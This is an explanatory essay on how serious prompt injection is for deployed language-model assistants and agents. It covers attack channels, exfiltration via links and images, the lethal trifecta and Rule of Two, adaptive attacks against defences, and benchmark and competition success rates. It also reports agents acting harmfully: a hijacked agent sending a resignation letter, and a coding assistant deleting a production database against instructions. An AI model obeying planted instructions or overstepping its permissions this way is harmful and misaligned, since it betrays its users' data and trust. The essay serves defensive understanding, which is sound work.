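# Is prompt injection a major practical risk for deployed language models?

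## What prompt injection is and what is disputed about it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker puts text into the model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. The attacker needs no stolen password and often no programming skill, because a sentence of plain English can be enough if it reaches the model.

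Companies now build language models into mail programs, browsers, search engines and programming tools, where much of the text the models read comes from strangers. Hardly anyone in computer security doubts that prompt injection can work, but people disagree about how much harm it does in practice, and so about how much expense and inconvenience a company should accept to guard against it.

### How several authors end up in one text

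A language model takes text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an application, the prompt comes from several sources. The developer writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that describe the job and list the tools the model may use. These tools are functions the model can call, for instance to search a mailbox or make a payment. The user adds a request. The software then fetches material that seems relevant, such as a web page or company documents, and joins it with the system prompt and the request into a single string.

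Joining text in this way can go wrong without any attacker. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison describes a program that answered questions using the documentation for one of his tools. Someone asked it about the meaning of life. The documentation didn't cover the subject, but the search step always returned its closest match, in this case release notes containing a sample prompt that told a model to act as a witty gerbil. The model followed that prompt and answered in the voice of a gerbil.

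Developers mark each part of a model's input with role tags, special markers that identify it as system instructions, user request, tool output and so on. They train models to give the system prompt priority over the user and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same stream as the text they label. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's role from the model's internal activity. They used identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the classifiers could pick up only the effect of the tags. When run on injected text, the classifiers identified the role that the text imitated, whatever its tag. For example, they classified a command in a web page as a user's request if it sounded like one. The method needs access to a model's internals,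 which in practice means models with published weights, so it explains the weakness better than it measures how the strongest commercial models behave.

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an older database problem in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into, say, a username field, and a carelessly written program pastes it into a command that the database then runs. The remedy is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for an equivalent for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for the material to work on. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current models. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,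 took the same view in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He wrote that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", so the model has no separation between instructions and data for a parameterised query to rely on.

### An email assistant asked for a summary

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her unread email. The application calls its mail tool, receives four messages and pastes them into the prompt, after the developer's instructions and her request. One message is from a stranger, who has included a line asking any assistant that processes the mail to write the summary in rhyme.

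The model now has to continue a text that contains two requests. It should treat the stranger's line as something to report, and mention in the summary that one sender wants rhymes, but it may instead write the summary in rhyme. The result depends on the model's training, on the wording of the line, and partly on chance, since most applications choose randomly among likely tokens.

The user has done nothing careless and may never open the message. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more harmful version, in which the planted email tells the assistant to forward sensitive tax documents to the attacker. Moving private data to a place the attacker controls is called exfiltration. This attack works the same way as the one that produced the rhyme, but differs in what the assistant can reach and whether it can send anything. An assistant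 that can send things is an agent, a model that takes actions through tools over several steps. According to Gavish's *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), an injection may work without any direct input from the user. An assistant that sorts incoming mail by itself would be an obvious candidate for such an attack.

A blanket rule against letting emails influence actions would prevent the attack in the example, but it would also block tasks the assistant is meant to do. One of Willison's sample requests is for an assistant to find the latest email with a travel itinerary, pull out the flight number and forward it to the user's partner. The assistant has to take the flight number from the email, but the email's contents shouldn't affect who receives it. If the user says "do what Anna asks in her message", Anna's message does contain instructions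 for the assistant. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Willison named the problem on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside had posted examples online. Goodside had prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to output a taunt instead, and GPT-3 followed it. Three days later a recruitment company released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and strangers quickly got it to post nonsense. These were direct prompt injections, in which the person using the system types the injected text. Willison has since said that he named the flaw but did not discover it.

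In an indirect prompt injection, the injected text sits in material that the system reads for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first academic account in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, and showed that an attacker needed no access to the victim's system. At the time, Bing Chat could read the page a user had open through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and hidden text on that page could steer the chat. They also described injections sent by email, hidden in images, or split so that a short first instruction fetches a longer one from elsewhere. They argued that when a model is connected to tools, processing retrieved text comes close to running a stranger's code.

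A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its maker trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for a drug. Unlike prompt injection, it needs no application and no second author. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text. Many people ignore the distinction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology filed jailbreaks under direct injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison called a misclassification in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*, and Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* uses "prompt injection" for both. The distinction matters when reading figures, because a high success rate for jailbreaks is weak evidence about the email assistant's vulnerability to prompt injection. Similarly, a filter trained on jailbreaks may stop a request for napalm but pass a polite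 request to forward the latest sales figures.

The practical dispute is mostly about indirect injection because of who gets hurt. A direct attacker usually works through his own account and can reach little that he could not reach anyway, unless the developer has given the application more access than its users should have. He may extract the system prompt or embarrass the company with a screenshot. An indirect attacker uses another person's access and can harm that person. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component tricked into using its privileges for an outsider. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he thinks language models are inherently confusable.

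### The dispute

People who consider prompt injection a major risk start from how language models are designed. A model has no enforced boundary between its instructions and the untrusted content it reads, meaning any input that someone other than the user or developer could have written. An attacker can keep rephrasing a request, and no list of forbidden phrases will catch every version. Willison often says that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because the attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. On this view, developers should assume that a stranger can make the assistant do anything it is able to do. Companies with strong commercial reasons to announce a solution have not done so. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Gavish, of Google's security team, wrote that it is not the kind of problem you solve and move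 on from.

It is safer to call prompt injection "unsolved" than "unsolvable". The Schneier essay calls it unsolvable but then concedes that nobody knows whether an immune model could exist. Either way, a developer shipping a product this year has to work with existing models.

David C also argues from history. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites used databases and few of those sites were protected. On this view, we should expect a quiet early period before a wave of breaches.

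Skeptics can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that prompt injection is a major practical risk. Willison himself notes that an application with no confidential data and no tools has little to lose, and that a translation program hijacked into talking like a pirate hurts nobody. Practitioners again put prompt injection first on the 2026 risk list of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that it would miss the top ten on incident counts alone. Models have also become harder to fool. *162 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, the running log on Willison's weblog, describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to one man's AI assistant and failed to make it reveal a secret. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from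 Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 attempts at indirect injection against Anthropic's coding tool, running three recent models, failed.

Willison agreed that training had made attacks much harder. He still advised against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed where 6,000 had failed. That is sound engineering advice, but the same reasoning would apply after any number of failed attacks, so it is a poor guide to how large the risk is.

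Explanations differ for why prompt injection has done so little damage so far. Sander Schulhoff, who runs competitions in attacking AI systems, puts it down partly to luck, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*. The host of that podcast, in the transcript *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, said that AI tools had so far had too little power and too few users to cause serious damage. Google, whose threat-intelligence staff searched the public web for planted injections in 2026, argues that attacks were hardly worth the effort, because injections were exotic and a compromised system often could not carry out the malicious action reliably. OWASP credits the defenders' hard work. If weak tools are the reason, harm should grow as companies give agents more access. If defence is the reason, companies that relax their defences will suffer more harm. If the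 newer models are simply robust, harm may stay low. Willison expects otherwise. He predicted that 2026 would bring a "challenger disaster" in the security of coding agents, referring to the space shuttle destroyed in 1986 by a known fault that earlier flights had survived. In August he wrote that he would dearly like to be wrong.

### What would make the risk major

One camp is arguing about whether an attack can succeed and the other about what attacks have cost so far, so both can be right. To set their evidence side by side, "major practical risk" needs a definition. Take it to mean that the expected damage is large enough to change how a sensible operator builds a system, or whether he deploys it at all. Over a year, and very roughly:

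expected damage = exposed systems × attempts per system × success rate × damage per success

Suppose 100,000 email assistants each receive ten planted messages a year, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. That makes 1,000 successful attacks. If each one only makes the assistant write a summary in rhyme, they do little harm. If each one costs its victim $5,000, the total loss is $5 million. An assistant that resists 99.9% of attacks can therefore be a nuisance or a serious liability, depending on the number of attacks and the harm each success causes, which a test of the model doesn't measure.

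Exposure is the number of deployed systems that read untrusted content while holding something worth attacking. For data theft, the systems that matter are those that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The evidence on exposure comes from system designs and adoption figures. A system's design can show that an attack path exists, but not that anyone will use it.

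Evidence of attempted prompt injection comes from web scans, which count planted injections, and from reports of real attacks by people acting for their own ends. Both sources miss many attempts. Google's scan used an archive of public pages that leaves out most social media, and no such archive contains private email. Scans also cannot show whether a model ever read the injections they found.

Controlled tests measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends heavily on whether testers replay old attacks or use adaptive ones, which they revise in response to the defence being tested. When researchers break a released product, they prove that its rate is above zero, but one working demonstration gives little indication of how many attempts it took.

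The best evidence of damage is incident records and investigations of real attacks, because they document actual losses. They undercount the damage, since a victim may never learn that an assistant leaked a file, or may have no reason to report it. Researchers' demonstrations and their severity scores describe what an attack could do, so they are evidence of potential damage.

Expert judgement is attractive because it covers all four quantities at once. That also makes a ranking hard to check, since an expert who ranks prompt injection first may be thinking of how many systems are exposed or of how bad the worst case would be.

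Multiplying averages can also mislead, because attackers choose their targets. If Google is right that attackers weigh costs against benefits, attempts will concentrate where success is likely and the payoff is large, and the true total will exceed the product of the four averages. The operator of a single system can ignore the first quantity. A translation program that holds no secrets remains a small risk however many other agents have access to bank accounts.

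## How access to tools and data determines the possible damage

A company can study its system's design to work out, before anyone attacks it, how much damage a successful prompt injection could do.

### Why there is no complete fix

Parameterised queries fix SQL injection completely because databases treat commands and data as different things. David C points out that remedies for other old flaws, such as buffer overflows, also depend on enforcing a separation between data and instructions.

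A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model may do so, because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text as one run of tokens. Developers can make this less likely by running a detector over the CV, training the model to give the recruiter priority, or marking where the CV begins and ends. David C objects that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Training protects a model only as far as it carries over to new wordings, whereas a parameterised query protects against every possible input.

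The argument applies only to today's models. David C wrote only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The Schneier on Security essay attributes some of the problem to training choices that developers could change, such as those that make models overconfident and eager to please.

Most later statements agree with the diagnosis. In June 2026, an OWASP report on agents again traced the problem to the single stream of tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Two months later, the leaders of OWASP's main list for language models told developers to stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. OpenAI's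 *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs published the same month, lists "assume context is untrusted" among its core principles.

Anthropic was more optimistic. When it published the test in which all 720 injections failed, Thariq Shihipar of its coding-tool team said the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) replied with a case he thought the company's safeguard could not handle. In it, a third-party software package comes with instructions to run a helper program before testing the code, and the helper is malicious. Following such instructions is part of a coding agent's job, and a human developer might well follow them too. Even a perfect method of telling instructions from data would not remove this danger, because the agent's task includes acting on what strangers have written.

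### Whether an unfixable flaw must be a costly one

None of this shows that prompt injection does much harm. The argument from design establishes only that the success rate is above zero, and that rate could be one in ten attempts or one in ten million. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, in which criminals trick people into handing over money or passwords. Nobody expects to eliminate those either, yet people still use email and telephones. In the same post, OpenAI said it expected to keep reducing the real-world risk.

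The rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts and a 95% chance in three hundred. This is why Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade. If each attempt has a one in ten million chance, a thousand attempts give the attacker about a one in ten thousand chance, which most businesses would accept for most purposes.

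Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one who keeps sending the same text to a model that reliably ignores it will keep failing. Repeated attempts can also reveal the attacker. David C thinks an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, so he advises operators to log failed tool calls and treat them as an early warning.

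An operator who can't reliably measure p, the probability that an attack succeeds, can still estimate how much damage one success could do. David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools and working out the worst he could do with them. This gives an upper limit, and the expected damage may be far lower. The limit is still useful because the operator controls it by choosing what to connect to the assistant, whereas p depends on the attackers' skill.

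OpenAI's guide defines three terms that companies can use to assess the possible damage. An agent's "reachable surface" is everything it can read, do or contact. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible once the security controls are working, and its "maximum completed effect" is the most serious thing it can finish before someone else has to make a decision. The guide describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, with independent approval required before anything goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records, and they may leave by another permitted route.

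### The confused deputy

A hijacked assistant is dangerous because it has more authority than the person who hijacked it. Security engineers encountered this problem, called the confused deputy, long before language models. In the textbook case, a computing service lets its customers run a compiler, a program that translates code, and the compiler has permission to write to the service's billing records. Customers choose the file where the compiler writes its output. A customer who has no access to the billing records names the billing file, and the compiler overwrites it.

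The programmers can fix this compiler by making it check each write against the permissions of whoever named the file. The check is possible because the compiler has a definite record of which file name came from the customer. A language model keeps no dependable record of which sentence in its input led it to send a message. The mail server can't detect the problem either, because the request comes with a valid login from an assistant that has permission to send mail.

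David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's message should not be able to either. This would solve the confused-deputy problem, but if applied strictly, it would also rule out Willison's flight-number errand, because the airline that wrote the email has no right to send mail in the user's name.

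### The lethal trifecta

A less drastic approach is to look for particular combinations of access that let an attacker do serious harm, and to avoid those. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out the exact conditions of his trifecta for data theft:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, by any mechanism that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model
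- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An attacker can't use an assistant to steal data if the assistant has no access to private data, if the attacker has no way to give it instructions, or if the attacker has no way to collect what it finds.

Developers can easily overlook some of the ways an assistant can leak data, because it doesn't need an email tool to do so. If it can open web pages, it can put stolen data in the address it requests, and the site's owner can then read the data in the server's log. The same thing happens if the data is in the address of an image that the assistant loads or a link that the user clicks.

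Two cases from 2026 show how narrow a channel for leaking data can be. Willison reported in May that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user's own inbox without asking for approval. Those emails could include images from outside websites, and when the user opened an email, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker. In July he described a leak from Anthropic's Claude, which could not make up web addresses but could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name through the links it chose. Anthropic has since closed that route.

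Companies usually respond to such reports by blocking the assistant's ways of sending data out, because an assistant without private data or outside content would be much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI states that the mode does not stop injections from entering the material ChatGPT reads or from making an answer wrong. Willison approved of the design, but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data.

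The trifecta covers only theft, but an injection can do harm without stealing anything. In a demonstration against its own Atlas browser, OpenAI planted an email in a user's inbox and then had the user ask for an out-of-office reply. The agent read the planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. An agent with permission to delete data can do damage without an outward channel. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, the live data behind a running service, despite instructions to change nothing. This was not an attack, but an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions, according to Help Net Security's account of the OWASP report.

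### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers destructive actions as well. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

To change state is to alter something, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. In a new session, the agent starts with an empty context, so nothing it read earlier can influence it. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check.

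Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot, which receives a spam message telling it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The developer could defeat the attack by restricting the bot to mail from trusted senders, so that the message never reaches the model, by running it in a test environment that contains no real data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Restricting the recipients inconveniences the user least. The other two options would make the bot much less useful, because it would ignore mail from strangers or have no real mail to work with.

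Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers risks that his trifecta left out, some of them worse than theft. But how well the rule works depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". Suppose an agent reads web pages and posts to its owner's social media account, but has no access to private data. An injection could make it publish a libel under the owner's name. The agent has all three properties, and so needs supervision, only if the account counts as a sensitive system. Otherwise it satisfies the rule even though it can still publish the libel. It is also hard to decide which senders to trust, because a criminal may have taken over a friend's account and colleagues often forward mail from outsiders.

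Meta itself warns that the rule does not address milder effects of an injection, such as false information in an answer, and that a user may confirm a warning blindly. An Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers supports the second concern. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it, according to Willison. Anthropic used the figure to promote an automated check that would have blocked 89% of those actions, so it had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly. Even so, approval by a tired user is a much weaker safeguard than the rule requires.

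### One attack on four versions of an assistant

Suppose a sales manager is negotiating with a buyer. The lowest price she will accept is in an internal memo and in her email. The buyer writes a passage telling any assistant that reads it to find this price and send it to him. Every version below uses the same model, which is equally likely to obey the passage once it has read it.

**A chat-only assistant** has no tools, so it can't look up the memo, and it reads the buyer's passage only if the manager pastes it in, perhaps when she wants help answering his letter. The most the buyer can hope for is a slanted reply, such as a summary that makes his offer sound generous. If the manager mentioned her lowest price earlier in the conversation, the assistant has that secret but can't send it to him as long as the chat window blocks outside images and she doesn't click on links.

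With a document store, the assistant can now search the company's files, including the memo. The buyer no longer needs the manager to paste anything, but he has to get his passage into the files, perhaps inside a brochure or tender document that somebody saves there. When the manager next asks about the negotiation, the search may return both the memo and the brochure. The assistant may then follow the passage's instructions and state the lowest price, but only to the manager, who already knows it. The buyer still gains only influence over what she reads, which could be worth money if she relies on the assistant to compare offers.

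Once the assistant can read her mailbox, the buyer needs only her email address. He can send a dozen differently worded messages at almost no cost, and so can anyone else. The assistant can also reach far more that is worth stealing, including years of correspondence and password-reset messages from other services. It still can't send anything, so the theft fails if the developer has stopped data from leaking through links and images. But deception becomes easier. The buyer might get the assistant to leave a rival's better offer out of the morning summary, or to report that the finance department has approved new bank details. She may well trust her own assistant more than an email from a stranger.

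If the assistant can read the manager's mailbox and send email, the attack works as the buyer intended, and the assistant emails him the price. An attacker can also request a password reset at another service, have the assistant forward the reset message, and take over that account. Willison gives an attack of this kind as an example. The attacker can also email the manager's customers and colleagues from her own address, which gives them good reason to believe him.

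A laboratory test of the model alone would find the same attack success rate for all four versions, but the possible loss ranges from a misleading summary to control of every account that the manager can reset through her email. Requiring her approval for each outgoing message would limit the possible damage from the last version to nearly that of the version that only reads, provided she checks each message before approving it.

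### How much access people and companies grant

The total possible damage from injections depends on how many assistants resemble the last version. Most of the figures on this come from companies with something to sell, and they are better evidence of broad patterns than of exact proportions.

The most detailed figures on what consumers let agents use come from a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Email came first at 36%, followed by browsers (33%), messaging (31%), cloud storage (29%) and calendars (27%). Fewer consumers gave agents access to health apps (23%) or financial accounts (20%). Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits if agents look popular. Its companion report on business, *2026* (2026), put companies' spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the size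 of the whole market a year earlier.

The 36% can hardly be a share of all adults. In a survey of 7,675 people by the communications agency Channel V Media, only 8% of US adults used agentic AI, as Rijo (2026) reported in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*. If Menlo's percentages refer to people who use agents, and if both surveys use the same definition of an agent, then about 3% of US adults, or roughly eight million people, have let one into their email. The 36% also includes both assistants that can only read mail and assistants that can send it, the difference that mattered most to the sales manager.

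Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that at the beginning of 2026, people outside software began to let agents manage calendars, control browsers and run scripts on their computers. Its reporter, who had covered cybersecurity for years, was wary of giving agents such access, but within a month of starting she had them sorting her email and filling out her expense reports.

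Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, all built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to promote. It sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser, made up 14% of the catalogue but 45% of downloads. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to encounter an injection on the open web, and that it can carry it out only if it has tools to act with. The trend therefore raises both exposure and possible damage. Downloads are an imperfect measure because they count installations rather than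 use. About 90% were for software-related tools, so the figures describe programmers much better than office workers.

Companies appear to give agents broad access while believing that they don't. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or considering agents. SecurityBrief UK reported that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% applied least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task needs. The others relied on broad standing permissions, and some never reviewed them. In the same survey, 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, but that figure may include ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't measure attacks. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* includes commentary on the results from Cequence,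 a security vendor that stands to gain business if companies worry about them.

Other surveys had similar results, and their publishers have similar interests. Akeyless, which sells identity security, surveyed 400 security and IT leaders for its *2026 State of AI Agent Identity Security* (2026). Of these, 60% said that agents could access sensitive data and 45% said that agents had already accessed data they shouldn't have. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, reported in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Such organisations would struggle to notice a hijacked agent, let alone work out afterwards what it had done. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose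 to third place in its 2026 list.

Oso, which sells tools for controlling agents' permissions, and the research arm of the data-security company Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. Workers touched only 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, and 31% of workers could change or delete data. Unused permissions do little harm while they belong only to an employee who has no reason to use them. But an agent running under that employee's account gets the same permissions, and an attacker who controls the agent can use any of them.

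## How often injections succeed in controlled tests

To use an agent's permissions, an attacker must first get the agent to obey him. Researchers estimate how often that happens by attacking agents in simulated offices, banks and code repositories. In tests published in September 2026, the success rate against a single model ranged from zero to 57%, depending on the agent's type of task, the attacker's strength and the safeguards around the model.

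### How a test is built

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that researchers still use. It simulates a bank, a travel-booking service, a workspace on the messaging service Slack, and an office with email, a calendar and file storage. The agent's tools change the simulated world, so a transfer lowers a bank balance. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The number of pairs has since passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

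In a typical case, the user asks the agent to summarise her unread emails and forward the summary to her team leader. The attacker wants the agent to send her calendar to an outside server. The testers put the attacker's text inside an email, where a stranger's words could realistically appear, and then run the agent on the user's task. When it has finished, a short program checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the calendar data out. The program checks only what the agent did, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds compromised. The testers repeat this for every pair of user task and attacker goal, and the attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

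The testers also give the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, because an agent that can't export a calendar will appear to resist any injection that tells it to. They also record how often the agent completes the user's task, since an agent can avoid every attack by doing nothing.

The first scores, from 2024, are now out of date. At the time, the models completed fewer than two thirds of the user tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than a quarter of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues described their attacks as relatively simple.

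A model can do well on many tests of this kind by ignoring every instruction in the material it reads, but it would then be useless to a user who says "do what Anna asks in her message". AgentDyn, a 2026 test by Li and colleagues, therefore includes helpful instructions from third parties alongside the malicious ones. It also sets longer tasks in shopping, everyday errands and the code-hosting site GitHub. *StepGuard* (2026) used both tests to measure a guardrail, a filter that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and counted completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

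### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test models is to write a set of attacks once and try them on every model. This makes models easy to compare, but a developer can see the attacks in advance and adjust a defence until it blocks them, whereas a real attacker can study the finished defence and then change the attack.

Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this makes. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, and attacked each one with methods adapted to it. The defences worked in four ways:

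- Some changed the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, and the "sandwich" defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Others changed the model, by training it further on examples of attacks.
- Filters such as Protect AI's detector used a separate model to classify inputs as safe or malicious.
- The remaining defences relied on a check hidden from the attacker. In one version, the defender asks the model to repeat a secret key while it reads a document, on the theory that an injection would distract it from doing so.

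The team used three kinds of automated attack. The first used the target model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would bring the model closer to the attacker's goal. The second trained an attacking model by rewarding it when it succeeded. The third was a search in which a language model proposed many variants of an attack, a program scored them, and the best ones became the starting point for the next round. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences for a share of $20,000.

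The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the human competitors broke all twelve. These attackers had many attempts and plenty of feedback, so 90% is not the rate an ordinary criminal would achieve on a first try. But the developers had offered their original figures as evidence of protection against determined attackers, and the study showed that the figures were weak evidence of that.

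Google DeepMind had found the same pattern while testing its Gemini models earlier in 2025. Existing defences greatly reduced the success of simple attacks but did worse against adaptive ones, SecurityBrief UK reported. One of the company's adaptive attacks, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, needs no knowledge of the model's workings. It generates candidate injections, tries them on the model, discards the weak ones and refines the rest until one works. In an email scenario, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Training had nearly halved the success rate, but a patient attacker would still usually have succeeded.

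An adaptive test can still make the attacker's job realistically hard. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker tries to extract sensitive information from a user's conversation with an assistant without having seen the conversation, so a single injection has to work across many different conversation histories. In other respects, the test is easier than a real attack. One of Google's automated attacks receives a probability score from the target after each try and uses it to improve the next one. An outsider attacking a commercial product would normally see only whether the attack had succeeded, and often not even that.

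### Public competitions

Competitions bring in people with ideas that a company's own testers may have missed. Gray Swan, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, has organised two large competitions with results for agents.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a 2025 competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their instructions. More than 62,000 attempts worked, or roughly one in 29. The competition covered both direct and indirect injection, and participants succeeded more often with indirect. They repeatedly got every model to produce every kind of forbidden behaviour in the contest. The organisers then collected some of the attacks into a fixed set and ran them again. A single attack produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks raised that figure to nearly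 100% for most models.

The success rate rises from one in 29 to at least one in five mostly because of how the attacks were selected. The lower rate includes all the participants' failed experiments, while the fixed set consists of attacks that people had already refined. The lower rate is a better guide to an amateur's first attempt, and the higher rate to an attack that a criminal buys or copies in finished form.

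The second competition focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered coding, tool use, and operating a computer through its screen. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

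A seventeenfold difference is large enough to matter to a company choosing a model. But the competitors found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. An attacker with such a strategy doesn't need to invent a new attack for each victim, and may not need to know which model the victim uses.

### The developers' results of September 2026

Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers to turn the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. It kept the attacks that transferred well between models. The scenarios involve serious harm, such as stolen data, deleted files and unauthorised payments. Developers now report the results in their system cards, which describe how they tested a new model.

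Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that an attacker drawing on 1,804 of these attacks had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports 8.5% for Astra on a nearly identical set, down from 27.0% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

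Models that did not take part in the competitions look more robust in these numbers than they should, because participants tailored their attacks to the models that did. Anthropic left its own older competition models out of the comparison for this reason. The benchmark also gets harder as Gray Swan adds new attacks. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts when Anthropic released it. The rate was 4.8% in the September card, which included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. By then Anthropic had also changed the setup so that some requests went to other models, but it found that this did not make the models less robust on this benchmark.

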